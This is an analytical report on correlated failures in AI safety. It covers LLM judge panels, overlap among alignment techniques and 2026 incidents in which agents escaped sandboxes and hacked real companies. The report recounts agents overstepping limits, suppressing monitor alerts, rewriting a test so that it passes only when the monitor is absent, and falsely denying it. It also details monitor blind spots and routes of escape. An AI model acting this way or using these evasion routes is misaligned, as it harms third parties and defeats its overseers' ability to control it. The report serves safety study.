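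Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a preprint, estimates how many independent opinions a panel contains. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

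Eckhardt and Lee's model would attribute such errors to hard items. Kohli measured difficulty by the disagreement among 100 human annotators, and found that it explained only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall. This does not refute their model, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model. The human majority is also a debatable standard for sentences on which people disagree. But the panel was also worth about two judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, so disputed labels are probably not the whole explanation.

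Two more recent preprints report similar findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges count as about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style does not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

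### Do alignment techniques have the same weaknesses?

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep an AI system from causing harm. Their 2025 preprint compares seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
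- AI systems collude with one another
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- models carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways

The table gives the number of conditions that they mark as a problem for each technique.

| Technique | Method | Conditions for failure |
|---|---|---|
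| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training reinforces those they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
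| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. The three cheapest techniques, the first three in the table, share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky, and recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses.

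They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the marks are uncertain. For example, they describe extreme capabilities as a danger for Scientist AI in the text but mark the point as unclear in the table. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. The low counts for these two techniques could therefore easily rise.

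The comparison also depends on what counts as one technique. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all train a model on judgements of its answers. Counting them as three techniques is like counting Buncefield's three alarms, which all relied on one gauge, as three layers. If they count as one, broad misbehaviour after narrow training threatens two of five techniques rather than four of seven.

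Also, not all seven techniques can be stacked as layers. Dung and Mai acknowledge that Scientist AI requires a different way of building the system, and that debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together. Unwillingness to pay also differs from the other conditions, because it means that nobody uses the technique. That layer is then missing, but a cheaper technique may still be in place.

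A bigger difficulty is that knowing two techniques share a condition for failure is not enough to work out how often they fail together. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing. Suppose such a condition arises in 20 per cent of cases, and two techniques can fail only when it does. If each then fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other, both fail in 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.2 per cent of cases. If each fails with probability 0.9, both fail in 16.2 per cent of cases, but the table of failure modes would look the same.

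Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning supports the general claim, because even in the milder case the joint failure rate is five times the independent estimate. But it gives no reason to expect that techniques with the same failure mode will usually fail together, and the four student programs with the cosine error rarely did. It would also be a mistake to assume that techniques with different failure modes won't fail together, since other student programs failed together because of different faults. Two techniques with no failure mode in common could still fail at the same time if, for example, a jump in capabilities also made models better at deception.

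Ghanem proposes a way to measure this dependence when one AI model writes software and another checks it. The tester compares how often the checker misses flaws the writer made with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses 30 per cent of the writer's flaws and 10 per cent of the independent ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Nobody had yet measured this ratio across models that build, defend and attack the same software.

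Researchers could test alignment techniques by planting a known bad behaviour in a model and counting how many techniques fail to remove it. Dung and Mai cite one experiment of this kind, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Three techniques together failed to remove the behaviour: human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against deliberately difficult prompts. This is direct evidence of a joint failure, but all three techniques further train the same model, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would fail alongside a different kind of technique.

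## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: an isolated test without behaviour monitors

Besides alignment training, a developer can test a model inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems. The developer can also use a *misalignment monitor*, an automated system that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception or unauthorised conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, ran a series of hacking tests with a sandbox but no misalignment monitor. AI agents in the tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but they did not connect the break-in with their own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

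Most of the evidence comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, in which the company describes its own failures.

### What protected the test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards in its products. In those products, OpenAI blocks dangerous hacking requests before they reach the model, gives its coding agents standing instructions to stay within bounds, and can have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them. Some of the agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a highly capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed.

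Safety therefore rested mainly on the sandbox. OpenAI had misalignment monitors, but it had built them mostly for the coding agents its employees use. In March 2026 they covered more than 99.9 per cent of that traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That figure excluded research workloads. The monitors were not running in the hacking tests, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, so the gap in coverage included OpenAI's most dangerous experiments.

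OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because they would have blocked the test itself. That reason does not apply to a monitor, which can report on an agent without making it worse at hacking. Standing instructions to stay within bounds would probably not have distorted the measurement either, because the task did not involve attacking other companies. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 per cent. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI checked.

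### The barriers that gave way

Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off workspace on a larger machine, and network controls blocked direct access to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that stores software packages. Agents could fetch packages from it without contacting the outside world. OpenAI also intended to keep agents in separate test runs from communicating with one another.

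Artifactory undermined two of these barriers, the separation between agents and the separation from the internet. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, and weaknesses in it gave them a route to the internet. Many workloads had shared a single login to the service. On 9 July two agents also took control of the virtual machines around their workspaces. When one of them then tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls stopped it as designed, so it went through Artifactory instead. Because both barriers depended on Artifactory, it was a common cause of failure.

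The agents were looking for answers to their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent was more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board the longer OpenAI let it work. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

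Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it, and received a good score, which made similar shortcuts more likely. When OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from training, it found that unauthorised probing had increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. Monitors on that run might have shown the trend in time to change the training.

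### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

The table lists the main warnings and decisions, with the kind of lapse each one involved.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response | Kind of lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Leaders of incident response still do not know about the board in early July | Unheeded alarm |
| 27 June | A security tool reports agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Unheeded alarm |
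| 4–5 July | Artifactory collapses and an alarm sounds | Staff repair the service but overlook the agents' cooperation | Partly unheeded alarm |
| 7 July | Hacking tests restart | OpenAI adds no misalignment monitor | Coverage gap |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI records no alarm about it | Coverage gap |
| 19–20 July | The security tool reports unusual account activity | Staff stop the tests, then connect them with Hugging Face | None, but the alarm came after the harm |

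An agent had left the first message on 12 May, asking whether anyone had a file missing from its task. By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI does not explain what the team that noticed this did with the information, but it clearly did not reach everyone who needed it.

The clearest case of an unheeded alarm came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. Responders traced the alarm to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as both a message board and a route through the network. This diagnosis was correct and came two weeks before the break-in, but the run continued. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasoning. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test, just as massing troops looked normal to Israeli analysts who were expecting an Egyptian exercise.

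Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the weak points they knew about. These repairs addressed the software but not the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

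The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website, and by that afternoon they had a new message board on the rebuilt service. The next day they exploited a separate weakness in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer had known about. The weakness was in a barrier, not in a monitoring layer, so a misalignment monitor could have caught the agents' conduct without anyone knowing about the weakness.

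At Hugging Face the agents used login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alarm on 19 July was about unusual account activity inside OpenAI's network, not about Hugging Face. The security tool detected the activity at 12.03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents took over one of the underlying computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. The following day, responders found Hugging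 Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched ones stolen in the break-in.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in if the pause had lasted until the company had stronger isolation or working monitors. A shorter pause for repairs might have achieved little. When OpenAI did stop for repairs in July, the agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

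### New barriers and the authority to stop a run

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and redesigned the network. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computer cluster. The redesign is also meant to prevent an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing the barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models with no live internet access.

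The November post also describes a continuous form of proof test, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the sandbox or contact agents they should be isolated from. A proof test of a switch checks one known function, whereas these models can look for routes that nobody has listed. If they find none, a route may still exist, but the models doing the testing are at least as capable as those the sandbox has to contain.

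OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alarms. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most serious alarms page them at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, a run continued even though the responders knew the alarm was genuine.

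This is a sensible default because stopping a test does little harm and is easy to reverse, like starting a bomber's engines on a weak warning of attack. Pauses still delay researchers' work, however, and a monitor that often stops harmless runs will create pressure to relax the rule. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page. By December, OpenAI was also using warnings during training to help decide whether to continue or change a run, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

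OpenAI announced its first set of measures on 18 August. Mia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research, called them "by no means sufficient" because the models were improving so quickly, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*.

### The four-stage monitor

On 29 October, OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four automated stages, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The first stage uses little enough computing power to run on a large volume of traffic, and each later stage uses more on fewer cases.

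| Stage | Method | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code to check evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation of sensitive workloads | The transcript, compared with network logs and other records |

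NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that stage 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

Two kinds of traffic skip stage 0 and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI's most advanced models learn from rewards, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The reviewer therefore checks all of this traffic instead of only the part that the probes select. It does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. However, skipping stage 0 means losing the probes' evidence, which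 comes from inside the model and does not depend on what the agent writes.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and setting with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. This would now include the July hacking tests if the model was capable enough. For other models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, the monitors cover most but not all workloads.

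Each of the four stages passes on only the cases it flags as suspicious, so a mistaken dismissal at any stage can end the review. The stages therefore do not provide four independent chances to catch the same danger. If each stage correctly passes on 95 per cent of the real cases it receives, the share that reaches a person is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. For traffic that skips stage 0, the share is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.

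Far fewer false alarms come with more misses, as they do when two missile sensors must agree. A reviewer also has several chances to notice when an agent misbehaves over many turns.

Stages 1 to 3 may also share blind spots, since language models often make the same mistakes when they judge one another's work. The network logs in stage 3 help because an agent cannot change them just by writing a misleading explanation. But a case reaches stage 3 only if the earlier stages flag it as suspicious.

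### The random 5 per cent

OpenAI set the probes in stage 0 to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It is still studying whether the probes can detect forms of misalignment that nobody has seen before. As a check, it sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes do not flag.

If the system samples events independently, the chance that it picks at least one of *n* events that the probes missed is

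1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the random check selects at least one event is 5 per cent for a single event, about 51 per cent for 14 events and about 90 per cent for 45. The check is therefore good at revealing misbehaviour that keeps recurring, but poor at stopping misbehaviour that does its damage the first time.

These figures are upper limits because the reviewer may not recognise every event it receives. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, the chance of catching at least one event falls to about 44 per cent for 14 events and about 84 per cent for 45. The figures also assume that each event is sampled independently. If the system sampled whole conversations, 14 events in the same conversation would be picked or missed together, and the chance of picking them would be only 5 per cent.

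The check adds very little to the first stage's detection rate. A stage that catches 95 per cent of real cases would pass on 95.25 per cent with the random sample included. The check is mainly useful as a proof test for the probes. If the reviewer found three real cases in the sample over a month, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in all, although an estimate from three cases would be rough.

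### Replay, outside test and a real detection

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test on its own system, using an incident its engineers had studied closely. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

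The recording was probably also an easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning. In their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, the models were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. A model that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

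According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes the warning would have allowed its staff to intervene well before the agents could access external services. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline in the August report. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed confidential data at 04.38 UTC on 11 July, and 30 hours earlier was late evening on 9 July. By then, agents had already reached a public website, early on 8 July, and run code in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, on the morning of 9 July. To precede the Modal incident, an alarm would have had to sound at least 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach. The replay supports the claim that the monitors could have protected Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that they would have protected the services the agents reached earlier.

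A replay also cannot show how people would have responded to the alarm. Staff already had a genuine warning on 27 June, so the new rule on pausing matters as much as the new monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, assessed the agents' behaviour during the July incident, and OpenAI drew on their assessment in its own analysis. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate exercise in which one employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. The two testers had access to the company's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered, and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitors.

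They found new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. Their unusually deep access makes the findings more credible than those of a test run from outside the company. But the exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July. It is good evidence that the old monitors had weaknesses beyond their limited coverage, but weak evidence about the four-stage design, which may have removed some of those weaknesses and added others.

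The best evidence for the new system is a real incident in September. During a training run, a model used a mistake in the DNS settings (DNS is the internet's address book) to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the agents came more than 11 days after their first contact with the internet following the restart. After the September incident, the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen the barriers, and resumed on 1 October.

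The network barrier failed in September and the monitor caught the failure, which is how defence in depth should work. The failure was also a test that nobody had designed the monitor to pass. However, one detection isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. OpenAI can count the escapes its monitors detected, but it wouldn't know about any they missed unless another layer found them.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

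In October two coding agents disabled parts of the monitoring themselves, which answered one of Rein and Kaufman's questions. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' comments on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. When the misalignment monitor stalled, the agent at first decided that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, which it did by emptying their recipient lists. The monitor continued to record its findings, but nobody was alerted. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent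 no messages.

Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from an example without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to apply only "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced an automatic test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, the agent wrongly said it had not.

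Both agents created hidden faults. In the first case, the detector worked but its alarm was disconnected. In the second, the Astra agent changed the proof test so that it would pass only if the monitor was missing. This was worse than the routine test at Buncefield, which could pass a switch that would be disabled afterwards. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run.

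OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. Monitoring still covered the agent but not the software. Measuring the share of agents monitored would not have revealed this other coverage gap.

The agents may have followed their instructions too eagerly without understanding why monitoring mattered. Alternatively, the models may tend to evade monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. OpenAI has not decided between these explanations and says it does not yet have a satisfying one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

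The first explanation fits the setting. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work, neither was attacking anything, and each had an instruction it could stretch to cover the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. But carelessness does not fully explain what happened, because both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring and then weakened it, one despite a warning and the other despite an explicit ban. The false denial is also troubling, though an agent that had lost track of its changes could have given the same answer.

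Two cases cannot settle the question, especially since OpenAI selected them because a monitor was involved. A better test would compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove equally important components unrelated to oversight. If the rates are equal, the agents probably have a general problem with interpreting instructions. A higher rate for monitors would make a specific tendency to evade them more likely. OpenAI plans paired evaluations that could make this comparison. It also plans to restart agents many times from the same point to see how they continue, and to examine the models' internal activity.

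The answer matters for training, but the monitoring has to withstand both kinds of agent. OpenAI already required a reviewing model, Auto-Review, for all internal use of Codex, and expected it to block attempts to get round security measures. It has now specifically instructed the reviewer to protect misalignment monitoring. This should help with cases like the two in October, although the reviewer is another language model and may accept the same bad argument that the agent did.

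OpenAI also plans to require a documented argument, called a safety case, that the monitoring of each category of workload is adequate. It would automatically shut down any workload that falls short, so this measure depends less on anyone's judgement. The measure works only if the agents cannot edit the system that does the checking.

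## One testing contractor and several AI companies, 2026

OpenAI used its own systems to run the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but AI companies also hire outside evaluators to test new models before release. In 2026 one of these contractors, Irregular, ran hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but had a live connection. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to get into the systems of real organisations. Nothing in the companies' statements suggests that any of them noticed at the time.

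### Why companies use outside evaluators

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it uses outside partners because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent. Irregular, a testing contractor, says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Irregular also says in a press release that OpenAI cited its evaluations in the safety documents for several models, and that both Anthropic and the UK government used its scoring framework.

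The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". In one scenario, the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. The instructions gave the company's name and its addresses inside the simulation, and in most runs the model stayed within the simulation. But the made-up name matched a real internet domain, and in a handful of runs the model attacked the real site.

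### Which incidents share a cause

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says every disclosure up to then referred to the same underlying issue, which originated in a single evaluation scenario. The companies' statements support the claim that the underlying issue was the same. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner. OpenAI (2026) and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests, and Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" issue, according to Shepparton News.

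Google confirmed its incidents later, on 18 September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said its Gemini model guessed login credentials for three websites it believed were part of the test. Irregular attributed the incidents to internet access that had been open by mistake.

| Company | What it reported | When it happened | How the company learned of it |
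|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents in seven runs | January 2026 onwards | It searched its own records in July and August |
| Google | Access to three companies' systems | May 2026 | Irregular told it at the end of July |
| OpenAI | A break-in at a real website | Not stated | Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Meta | A break-in at one company | Not stated | Not stated |

Irregular's second claim conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each incident had a different fictional scenario. The open connection is therefore the cause common to all the incidents. The matching name explains only some of them, including OpenAI's, one of Anthropic's and, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, one of Google's. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University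 of Surrey, objected to Irregular's wording: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Irregular had not published a total count.

### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, involving six runs and three models:

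- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company whose name matched the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
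- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its released models. Anthropic left these off to measure what the underlying models could do, but, as with OpenAI's tests, that was no reason to run them without monitoring. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

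The victims did not report the intrusion either. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, which limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic.

Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching old records, and it searched only because another company had published an account of its own failure. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time for a warning while the runs were still going.

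With only six such runs, reviewing a sample was unlikely to find any. A random 5 per cent of transcripts, the share OpenAI later checked, would have had about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one. For a 90 per cent chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 32 per cent of all transcripts, and it would still have found the problem only after the damage was done.

The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs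 of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### One supplier and one assumption

One supplier was a common cause of failure for the four companies because all their tests depended on how it had set up its environments. The tests had looked separate because the companies compete with one another and have their own models and safety staff.

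Suppose a contractor has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. If four companies each use a different contractor, the chance that at least one company has an open connection is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The chance that all four do is about 1 in 160,000. If they share a contractor and its setup, both chances are 5 per cent. In this example, sharing makes the failures happen together, though each company's own risk stays the same. It also means that an absence of reported problems at four companies is little more reassuring than at one.

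The more serious dependence was inside each test, where safety relied on the environment being closed. Anthropic assumed that it was, so switching off the product safeguards and doing little live monitoring seemed acceptable. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. When the assumption proved false, only the model's own judgement was left to stop an attack, and the prompt had misinformed the model. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

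The open connection was also a hidden fault. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until the July search. A simple proof test, such as trying to load a public website from inside the test machine, should have revealed it.

In July Anthropic thought Claude's false belief that it was in a simulation explained most of what had happened, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its view. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue its task, so a truthful prompt might not have been enough to stop it.

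A second layer of monitoring adds less protection if it relies on the model's own account of its environment. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claim that it was in a simulation misled them. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

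### The contractor's responsibility and the companies'

The strongest argument for sharing a specialist contractor is that it can fix a fault for all its clients at once. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later and Google by the end of the month, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Four separate contractors with the same fault would each have had to discover it.

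Irregular also argues that the incidents were hard to detect. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the hacking that the models are supposed to do. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal runs would produce about 100 false alarms for every real incident.

This is a reasonable defence of a monitor that has to judge whether hacking is legitimate, but a poor excuse for missing the open connection. In a closed environment, any traffic to a public address is a sign that something is wrong, whatever the model intends. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing internet access was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

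The companies could have found the problem too. Anthropic had the transcripts and, once it looked, identified three incidents in about a day. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's public explanation focused on Irregular's mistake, although Meta promised a full retrospective. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its real-time detection of unusual behaviour, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. These are sensible questions, because a company that hires an evaluator still needs to supervise its model.

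Google said its incidents caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time after detecting that it had reached a real company. Stopping is better than continuing, but it is weak evidence of a reliable safeguard, since a model that stops only half the time would still have about a 1 in 8 chance of stopping three times in a row. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack.

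### The British test with the internet switched on

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem with agents it had deliberately given internet access. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It also had the developers' hacking filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

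In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The connection was known to be open, but AISI had no monitor built to follow the evaluation live. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert depended on one agent's use of Tor, and staff found many of the other actions only when they reviewed the runs.

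AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It also found that errors in some prompts had led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. This may have pushed them to look elsewhere, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

The rate of 10 runs in 122 is far higher than Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, but the two figures measure different things. AISI repeated one difficult challenge with internet access, while Anthropic searched a large collection of tests, most of which had probably worked as intended.

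### New rules for test environments

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external ones, with a new classifier on the internal tests that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

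- Keep tests offline by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real test.
- Check that the task has a solution, because agents are more likely to go out of bounds when it has none.
- Tell the model what it must not do, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access.
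- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

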